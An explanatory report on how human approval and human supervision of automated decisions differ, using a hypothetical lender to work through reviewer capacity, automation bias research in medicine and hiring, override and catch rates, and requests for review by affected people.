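# Human approval and human supervision of automated decisions, and how firms should answer requests for information, help and correction

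## What separates approving a decision from supervising it

Lenders, employers, online platforms and public bodies use software to decide matters such as who gets a loan, who reaches an interview and whose account closes. An automated decision is an outcome about a person that software produces, whether or not the software uses AI. Such software makes mistakes, and the usual remedy is to involve a person in one of two main ways. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, no decision takes effect until a person has contributed to it, usually by approving it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, decisions take effect by default, and a person can prevent, change or reverse them. Writers often swap the two terms, which hides how differently the two arrangements work when the software is wrong.

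A hypothetical lender decides 10,000 loan applications a month. Its system grants 7,000 and refuses 3,000. Of the refusals, 240 (8%) are wrong, meaning the lender would have granted the loan if the system had used accurate facts and applied the lender's criteria properly. With twenty working days in the month, the system refuses 150 applications a day, 12 of them wrongly. It presumably also grants some loans it should have refused, but this example leaves those out because the people who receive them are unlikely to complain.

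The lender is the deployer, meaning the firm or public body that uses the system under its own authority, as opposed to the company that built it. The applicant is the affected person. A reviewer examines an individual decision, either before it takes effect or because somebody has asked for a review. A supervisor watches how the system runs, or reads the record of what it did, and can intervene. An override is a decision by either of them to depart from the system's output. Reviewer and supervisor are roles, and in a small firm one employee may fill both.

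### The gate and the switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approval from supervision by what would happen without the person, not by how close the person is to the machine. If no decision can be made without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system makes decisions unless someone interferes, and the person can prevent, alter or override them, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

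The test draws a distinction that is missing from older classifications. In 2000 the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale of levels of automation that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Moving from level 5 to level 6 is just one more step on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because the approval requirement is a gate and the veto window is a switch.

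The lender could build either approval or supervision. In both versions, a reviewer sees all 150 of the day's refusals on the same screen, with the same information. With approval, a refusal letter goes out only when she presses "approve". With supervision, it goes out at the end of the day unless she presses "stop". When she has time and pays attention, the two versions may give identical results. They differ if she is ill and nobody covers for her. With approval, 150 people wait for an answer, including 138 whom the lender would rightly have refused and who could have been looking elsewhere. With supervision, all 150 receive refusals, 12 of them wrong.

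However, the test only covers structure. A reviewer who presses "approve" 150 times without reading anything is still a gate, and the same 12 wrong letters go out. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off counts as in the loop however routine it has become. The label "in the loop" alone therefore does not indicate whether the reviewer resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output because a system produced it.

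A supervisor who sees a refusal and deliberately leaves it alone makes no causal difference to it, because it would have gone out anyway. Her restraint still has some value, since she would have stopped a bad refusal. When she turns a refusal into a loan, she is as necessary to that outcome as any approver would be, so the two roles can look the same in a single case. Over the whole month, however, an approver is necessary for all 3,000 refusals, while a supervisor is necessary only for the outcomes she changes.

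### Supervision in real time, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux divide supervision by when it happens. In real-time supervision, which they call synchronous, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene immediately. At the lender, a supervisor might see on a dashboard that refusals have doubled, find that a salary data feed has failed, and halt the system before the day's letters go out.

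Supervision afterwards, or asynchronous supervision, relies on logs and audits. For example, an analyst at the lender reads a sample of last month's refusals, finds that the system treats irregular self-employed earnings as no earnings at all, and has the setting changed. The change helps next month's applicants, but on Baum and Laux's account it comes too late for those already refused, because this kind of intervention acts on the process rather than the individual decision. A lender can still write to the people it refused and reopen their applications, but someone has to choose to take that separate step. This possibility is why the definition of human-on-the-loop above includes reversing a decision.

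*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of supervision after the fact. The study followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The assistant answered students without waiting for a tutor. Each week, every tutor read anonymised logs of at least five conversations and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers. The lecturer used the collected feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

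The third kind, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, consists of limits that people set before the system decides anything. The lender's credit committee might rule that the system may never refuse an applicant merely for having no credit history. Nobody watches the individual decisions. The committee judges whether the range of refusals open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a given refusal was acceptable. Calling this supervision stretches the ordinary word, and Baum and Laux see that they need to separate it from plain design, since every design choice constrains what a system does later. They require that the limit apply to a live process in a particular setting, and that the people who set it be able to look at the results and revise it. The committee's rule therefore qualifies if the committee revisits it each quarter, but is just part of the design if nobody can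 reopen it during the system's life.

On this account, a supervisor who looks at the day's refusals in one batch at five o'clock is still supervising in real time if she can stop a letter before it goes, so elapsed time does not separate the first two kinds. Baum and Laux's own example here is a batch of decisions that the firm releases only after review, which fits poorly with the rest of their scheme. A reviewer is a gate by their own definition if the batch waits until someone has looked at it, and a switch if the batch leaves at six regardless. A firm describing its process would do well to say whether decisions wait for review.

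### One process, several arrangements

Whether someone is in or on the loop depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. It asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though someone may have adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand. The same driver can therefore approve lane changes, have the power to override the route, and set limits on braking in advance.

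The lender's process could be just as mixed:

| Part of the process | What the person does | Arrangement | If the person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of large loans | Approves each one | Gate | The applicant waits |
| All other refusals | Can stop a letter until the end of the day | Switch, in real time | The letter goes out |
| The 7,000 approvals | Reads a sample each month | Switch, afterwards | The system keeps its current settings |
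| Applicants with no credit history | Sets a rule against automatic refusal | Limit in advance | The last version of the rule stays in force |

Firms are often advised to mix these arrangements. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend layering them according to what is at stake, for example by requiring individual approval for credit above a certain value. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), describes a mix at Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks produce reports for their regulators. Suade Labs keeps a human in the loop for the product itself, because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and mistakes are costly. It uses supervision for tuning the model, so that people can adjust whether the system leans towards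 false alarms or missed cases. A company that says it "has a human in the loop" therefore tells an applicant very little unless it also says for which decisions.

### Disputes over the vocabulary

The distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop" has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it bears on whether a use of force is lawful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in the weapons debate, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give feedback from which the system could learn. Only the second clearly requires human approval before an action goes ahead. Someone who labels training examples, for example, may never take part in a decision about an actual applicant.

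Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. They point out that a remotely controlled machine has a real loop, in which sensors send information back and motors receive instructions, whereas a loan decision has no such return path. They argue that the metaphor lets firms imply safety without saying what the person does, much as greenwashing lets firms imply that they protect the environment. Their complaint is fair, but the gate and switch test answers much of it by replacing the metaphor with a question that a firm can answer about its own process.

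"Over the loop" is the term most likely to mislead. In PDPC's framework it means the same as "on the loop": the person monitors and can take control when something unexpected happens. The framework's example is a satellite navigation system that offers several routes, lets the driver pick one and allows changes on the way, although picking the route at the start looks more like a gate by Baum and Laux's test. Computer Weekly reported that Singapore's DBS Bank took the over-the-loop approach for a model that looks for money laundering. Darapaneni and colleagues use "over the loop" for a more distant role, setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance, and keep "on the loop" for the person who monitors and handles exceptions. Two banks could therefore both report a human over the loop even if one has someone watching transactions and the other has a committee that meets once a quarter.

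Even the term "in the loop" has no single fixed meaning. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies it to systems in which AI drives the decisions and humans intervene selectively, which in most cases is what others call "on the loop". Where the human keeps the final decision, the paper's preferred term is "AI-in-the-loop". Anyone who finds one of these terms in a contract or policy should ask what happens if the person does nothing.

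### Whether an approver is overseeing

Baum and Laux conclude from their test that the human oversight required by law, for example in the EU's AI Act, is a form of supervision, and that approving decisions does not amount to it. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared, and who is in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer stands outside the process that produces the decision, whereas a person whose click the system needs is part of that process, "a component of the machine's operational logic". Faas and colleagues, who include Baum, likewise say that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

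The ordinary view, however, is that approving a decision is a way of overseeing it. PDPC describes human oversight in the in-the-loop arrangement as "active and involved". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) presents both arrangements as ways of providing real-time human oversight. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, who can consult an algorithm's list of recommended candidates before choosing whom to contact. They call this human-in-the-loop and treat the recruiters' assessment of the list as oversight. This view fits common sense. If the lender's reviewer opens a file, sees that the system has misread a salary and declines to confirm the refusal, she has checked an output and prevented a harm, and it would be strange to say that she was not overseeing anything.

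Baum and Laux reply that she holds two roles at once. As approver she is part of the process, and as overseer she watches it from outside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux also co-wrote, similarly describes a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and overrides its mistakes as both a user and an overseer.

I̶t is a consistent reply, but it gives up most of what made the claim surprising.

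Whether a reviewer counts as an approver or a supervisor depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, as the self-driving car shows. If the process is the lender's whole decision, ending with the letter, the reviewer is a required step inside it. If it is only the software, ending with a proposed refusal, she is outside it, correcting what the software produces by default. With the narrower boundary, an attentive approver seems to pass Baum and Laux's own test for a supervisor. The dispute is then largely about where the process ends, and the ordinary view still holds for approvers who actually examine the proposed decisions.

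Two parts of the strict claim remain useful. First, an approval step is not evidence of oversight, however many approvals the log contains. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, separates ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Likewise, a supervisor's dashboard is not evidence of oversight if nobody watches it. Second, an approver is badly placed to notice when her own reviewing gets worse. If the lender's reviewer has confirmed all 150 refusals by ten in the morning, somebody else has to read the log and ask how she finished so quickly. Baum and Laux therefore suggest that where the approver must also be the overseer, the deployer should add an independent overseer who reviews patterns across many decisions.

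### The request from the affected person

Approval and supervision both leave the initiative with the deployer. A third route to a human starts when the affected person asks for an explanation, help, a correction or a fresh decision. Darapaneni and colleagues class such rights, including the EU right to contest certain automated decisions, under redress, separately from oversight. In causal terms, a review on request resembles a switch, because the refusal stands by default. But the applicant starts the review, and may know things that nobody at the lender does, for instance that the debt on the file belongs to someone with the same name. When the reviewer and the supervisor have both missed a wrong refusal, the applicant's request may be the only thing that brings it back to anyone's attention.

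## Approving each decision before it takes effect

If a reviewer stops a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, the applicant doesn't have to ask for information, help or correction. The reviewer's chance of stopping it depends largely on choices the lender made earlier, such as how much time to give reviewers and how to treat those who disagree with the system.

### From the queue to the letter

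Suppose the lender's system proposes to refuse a self-employed applicant because it has counted irregular earnings as no earnings. The case joins a queue with the day's other 149 refusals. The lender must supply a complete file, have enough reviewers for the day's volume, and hold the refusal letter until someone has decided. If the letter goes out sooner, the refusal takes effect before anyone has approved it.

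The reviewer then opens the file, which should hold the applicant's own documents alongside the system's output. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output come with a confidence score and a clear rationale. These don't help much if the reviewer sees only the data the system extracted. If the system wrongly records an applicant's income as zero, the reviewer can confirm that a refusal follows from that figure, but she needs the bank statements to find the error.

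The reviewer also has to know the lender's criteria and how the system tends to fail. The EDPS advises showing trainees a sample of real failures, since this can reduce automation bias. Attention is harder to train because it drops when nearly every output is right. Airport security partly addresses this with software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The lender could similarly plant refusals with known errors in the reviewer's queue.

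Next she approves the refusal or changes it, and both options have to work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the outcome, such as a stop button that does not work. The lender's "change" button would be another if it only sent the application back to the same system for a second score.

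The reviewer then records her reasons. Expecting to explain herself may make her more careful. But Sterz and colleagues point out that if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who doubts that she can justify an override may let the output stand. The lender can remove this imbalance by asking for a line of reasons whether she accepts the output or overrides it, for example the name of the document she checked. An extra minute on each of 3,000 refusals takes 50 hours a month.

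Finally, the lender releases the decision. This step fails if the software that prints the letters still uses the system's original output and the applicant receives a refusal that the reviewer had overturned.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Sterz and colleagues reduce these requirements to four conditions. They wrote them for anyone who oversees a system, but an approver needs to meet them just as much. She must be able to take some action that averts the harm ("causal power"). She must have enough information to see the risk and know which action would avert it ("epistemic access"). She must be free to decide on that action and carry it out ("self-control"). And she must want to reduce the risk ("fitting intentions"). On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result even if she lacks fitting intentions. A lender that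 withholds the bank statements therefore cannot fairly blame its reviewer for failing to notice the wrong figure.

EDPS adopts the list but interprets "freedom to act" differently, and an approver needs freedom in both senses. Sterz and colleagues focus on the reviewer's own state. She lacks self-control if she is exhausted, or if the work is so dull that her mind wanders. EDPS is more concerned with the employer, since people who fear the consequences of overriding a decision will not do it.

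Poland's job centres show how reviewers can hold formal power and hardly use it. From 2014 to 2019 they used a points system with 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. About a third were given a profile that excluded them from most regular programmes. A counsellor held the interview, entered the answers and could then accept or change the software's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Many evidently knew about the option, since 49.3% of counsellors had used it at least once.

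A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people to handle. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate as about 20 seconds a question. EDPS adds that counsellors lacked clear guidance on when to override a profile, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared repercussions if someone later questioned a change. Some counsellors therefore could not use the override that the software provided, and the rest had little time to check whether a profile was wrong and good reason to leave it alone.

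A low rate of changes does not prove any of this by itself, since a system that was nearly always right would also produce one. But in an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so general agreement with its results seems unlikely to explain the low rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors also shaped the result earlier, through the answers they ticked. For instance, the form had no entry for homelessness, and one way counsellors dealt with this was to make sure a homeless person got the lowest profile whatever the score. Such judgements were not recorded as overrides, and the unemployed person could neither see the ticked answers nor appeal against the profile. The government abolished the system after Poland's constitutional court ruled against it in 2018,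 on the separate ground that parliament should have defined which data the system used.

The Polish case reveals less about intentions, which EDPS illustrates with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management set targets for how many went out, and many employees processed them without proper review. A lender that pays its reviewers by the number of cases they close should expect similar behaviour. EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

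### Ten minutes a case

The lender can work out in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the requirement as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the total reviewer time available. Reviewing 3,000 refusals a month at 10 minutes each takes 500 hours. If each reviewer can spend 125 hours a month on this, the lender needs four reviewers.

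With two reviewers, the lender has 250 hours of review time a month. If they spend 10 minutes on each case, they clear 75 of each day's 150 refusals. After a month, 1,500 people are waiting, about 120 of whom should have had a loan, and anyone who joins the queue then waits 20 working days. To keep up with all 150 refusals a day, the reviewers can spend only 5 minutes on each.

Four reviewers are not really enough either. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a review team as a queue in which cases arrive at random. The average wait before anyone opens a case is

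W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, c² measures how much review times vary, and s is the average time the team takes to complete a case. The first factor equals 4 when the team is 80% busy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. At 100% the wait grows without limit, because hours lost on a quiet morning never come back while a busy afternoon still adds to the pile. Four reviewers with exactly 500 hours of work are at 100%. A fifth brings them down to 80%.

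Monthly averages also hide peaks in the review workload. In simulations of fraud checks on one dataset, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) found that an average of 46% of events went to human review. A team able to review 50% of events would still have had more than it could handle in 40.8% of the simulated periods.

Once a queue has built up, every minute spent on one application delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who takes those delays into account will rationally check fewer outputs and spend less effort on those she checks. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how, when decisions far exceed the capacity to verify them, approval remains a formal requirement but reviewers base it on proxy signals rather than on an understanding of the case. A reviewer might, for example, approve any refusal with a high confidence score.

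These arguments are theoretical, but Naito cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Rushed reviewers presumably favour whichever answer takes less work, which at the lender means confirming the refusal. Handling complaints also uses up some of the time saved. If 60 wrongly refused applicants complain and each complaint takes an hour, the lender loses 60 of the 250 hours it saved by halving the review time.

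### Who judges first, and who judges again

The cheapest design shows the reviewer the system's output at once, but the output then acts as an anchor. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists in an experiment moved their assessments towards the AI's output, and more so under time pressure. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared software that recommends an answer with software that helps people weigh hypotheses. People who saw a recommendation took 28.9 seconds a case, against 48.5 for the hypothesis group, and accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the recommendation made people more inclined to give a positive answer than a control group, and the hypothesis design did not. A lender that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would miss a shift like this.

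Alternatively, the reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the output. Ghanem (2026) recommends this for software security in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, arguing that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary swayed shoppers more when they read it before customer reviews than after them. Recording the first judgement also lets the lender see how often reviewers abandon their own view after seeing the system's.

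If this adds two minutes a case, it takes the lender 100 hours a month, and it protects only partially. The pathologists had also made an unaided assessment, yet in the AI-assisted one they gave the AI's advice nearly as much weight as their own initial view. Reviewers may also not read an output that appears late. In a study of time-critical medical decisions, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had answered and moved on before a correct recommendation appeared in 103 of 306 decisions, and before an incorrect one appeared in 31 of 102. The lender can prevent this by blocking the decision's release until the reviewer has seen the output and looked again at any disagreement.

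The lender can also add a second reviewer, which is known as the four-eyes principle. In sequential review, the second reviewer checks her colleague's decision. The EDPS considers this suitable where there is time for deliberation, but the system's output and her colleague's decision can both anchor her judgment. She also has to read the refusals her colleague confirmed, not only the overrides, because any remaining wrong refusals are among them. In parallel review, the two reviewers judge the same case without knowing each other's view. This takes twice the time of a single review, and the lender needs a rule for disagreements.

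Even two reviewers who work independently catch fewer errors between them than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses 40% of the 240 wrong refusals. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same 16%, or about 38 cases. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer misses 10% of an easy half and 70% of a hard half, each still misses 40% overall, but both miss the same 25%, or 60 cases. Ghanem, drawing on older work on software reliability, writes the chance that two checks both fail as the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. In this example, the chance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The same formula applies to the system and a single reviewer, who may well struggle with the applications that the system gets wrong.

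The table estimates the resources the lender would need for each of the four designs, assuming that a sequential second check takes five minutes. The reviewer numbers are minimums, with no spare capacity for peaks in workload.

| Design | Minutes per refusal | Hours a month | Reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shown first | 10 | 500 | 4 | Judgement drifts towards the output |
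| Own judgement recorded first | 12 | 600 | 5 | The reviewer may still give way, or ignore the output |
| Two reviewers in sequence | 15 | 750 | 6 | The second is anchored on the first |
| Two reviewers working independently | 20 | 1,000, plus disagreements | At least 8 | Both can miss the same hard cases |

These figures cover only refusals. The system's 7,000 approvals take effect without review, including any loans that applicants cannot afford to repay. Reviewers who see only refusals can only turn refusals into loans, and they will occasionally overturn a correct refusal. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at 10 minutes each would take 1,667 hours a month, or fourteen reviewers, so the lender has to choose which decisions to review.

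## How often reviewers catch the system's errors

The lender's reviewers justify their 500 hours a month only if they notice a good share of the 240 wrong refusals. Automation bias can lead them to make two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she accepts a wrong output, for example by confirming a refusal that rests on a misread salary. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, if the lender's software highlights doubtful entries in each file but fails to highlight a debt that belongs to someone with the same name as the applicant, she may never look at that line.

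### What a low override rate can mean

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she detects and changes. Her override rate is the share of all outputs that she changes, rightly or wrongly. The lender can calculate the override rate from its log, but to calculate the catch rate it has to know which refusals were wrong, and it relies on reviewers to find that out.

Suppose the reviewers catch 50% of the wrong refusals and never overturn a correct one. They turn 120 refusals into loans, at a cost of just over four hours of review each, and the other 120 wrongful refusals go out with a reviewer's approval. The override rate is 120 out of 3,000, or 4%. But very different situations produce the same 4%:

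| Situation | Wrong refusals by the system | Caught | Catch rate | Wrongful refusals that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate system, with reviewers who miss nothing | 120 | 120 | 100% | 0 |
| The lender's system, with reviewers who catch half | 240 | 120 | 50% | 120 |
| The lender's system, with reviewers who change 120 files at random | 240 | About 10 | 4% | About 230 |

In the last case the reviewers also grant about 110 loans that the lender should have refused.

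Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the cases. They could have reached it by examining every case carefully, if the system were right 95% of the time, or by rarely looking beyond the score. Later events don't easily settle the question either, because a high score may bring a woman protection that prevents the predicted violence.

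A deployer that knows how often its system is wrong can use the agreement rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate. If the lender's reviewers agreed with 95% of refusals, they would change 150 a month. Even if all 150 changes were correct, the reviewers would miss 90 of the 240 errors, so their catch rate could not exceed 62.5%.

To estimate the catch rate, the lender can ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of the confirmed refusals again, without seeing the earlier decisions. If reviewers catch 50% of errors, 120 of the 2,880 confirmed refusals are wrong, so a sample of 240 should contain about ten errors. Checking the sample takes 40 hours at ten minutes a file. The staff who check will miss some errors too, so the estimate will be too high.

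### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide in advance which suggestions are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and classify them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

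When the system's suggestion was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct for 19.8% of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 24.8% and very experienced ones for 45.5%.

Diagnostic Imaging noted that the experiment had no comparison with unaided reading, so these numbers are not reliable catch rates. The radiologists might have misjudged some of those mammograms anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the researchers simulated the AI. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, a far higher error rate than the lender's 8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* nevertheless considers the experiment the clearest estimate of its kind, and the gap of roughly 37 to 60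 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience protected readers more fully against false AI findings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, so a larger sample might show some effect on very experienced readers too. Still, a lender that assigns its newest staff to review refusals is probably choosing the people most likely to go along with the system.

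In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 scenarios, five without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, a third of which were wrong. Five specialists had scored the possible drugs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

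Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The more familiar clinicians were also less accurate and more confident. They did not catch the system's errors by resisting it, because they rejected its good advice as well. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 on its own, almost twice what clinicians achieved with its help.

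### Missing what the system does not flag

More recent evidence on omission comes from a commercial AI product rather than a simulation. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, and then the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

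On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also paused on these images slightly less often. Because the same readers looked at the same cancers both times, the comparison fills the gap in the 2023 experiment, but every reader used the AI second, and the order could have had some effect. The study was also small. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that it covered one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

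False alarms did much less damage. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, since people may dismiss a false flag. However, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. If the lender's software highlighted every entry that might conceivably be wrong, its reviewers would need more time and would presumably start ignoring the highlights.

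*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) appears to show the opposite. Radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Hall (2025), in *AI Facilitates Greater Accuracy and Longer Fixation Time on Suspicious Areas*, reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms and that their AUC, a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy cases, was 4% higher with AI. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ.

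Both results can be true, because the 2025 experiment measured performance across all cases, whereas Taib and colleagues looked separately at cases the AI got wrong. Software that helps on most files can raise average accuracy while making people worse at finding its mistakes. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of the lender's reviewers, since one who confirmed every refusal without opening a file would be right 92% of the time but catch none of the system's errors.

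### Overriding a correct output

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined double reading, where a second person checks a first opinion on a scan. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers' odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers' better correction rate did not make up for them.

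Reviewers can also change outputs that were right. The hiring and lending experiment mentioned earlier, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023, shows how. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public played job or loan applicants, adding up numbers against the clock and deciding how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

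About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally readily, but neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

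The advice still influenced their decisions. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared when they had advice from the fair AI, and with the generic AI they tended to favour men instead. The reviewers took on the system's bias even though they rejected many of its recommendations, and a firm that saw only the high override rate would not suspect it.

In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, people followed the system much more closely. Participants saw simulated recommendations with different degrees of racial bias, then chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified. Participants' choices reflected the bias, as the title of HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates. The equal qualifications may be part of the reason, since they gave participants little basis for rejecting the recommendations.

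Wrong overrides can outnumber right ones when most outputs are correct. The lender's system correctly refuses 2,760 applicants. If reviewers overturn 5% of those refusals, they grant 138 loans they should have refused. At a 50% catch rate, they correct 120 wrongful refusals. Some of the 138 borrowers will be unable to repay. The lender should therefore record wrong overrides as well as missed errors, or it may reward a reviewer who simply approves more applications.

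### Whether a person and a system do better together

Recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex provide a more favourable case from ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They measured the ratio of women's chances of selection to men's, where 1 means parity. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched for themselves reached 0.813, and those who looked at the recommendations before searching reached 0.854.

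The gain came mainly from the extra search. Candidates whom recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, while those they found afterwards had one of 0.876. Recruiters at Jobindex could search for people the system had overlooked, which an "approve" button does not allow. But recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed from the start. A ratio closer to 1 also does not show that recruiters contacted the right individuals.

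Results are less encouraging across a wider range of tasks. Wilson and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that benchmark, combinations did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. They also tended to do better where the AI was no better than the people, and worse where it was.

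That comparison is demanding, because a reviewer can make better decisions with the system's help than without it and still do worse than the system alone. The result means the lender cannot assume that adding a person improves decisions. It does not mean the lender should remove its reviewers, because the system cannot detect that an income figure in its own data is wrong.

Newer systems make fewer errors, but reviewers do not necessarily catch those that remain. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that generative models' fluent language may make a wrong answer sound more certain than it is, which is plausible but untested.

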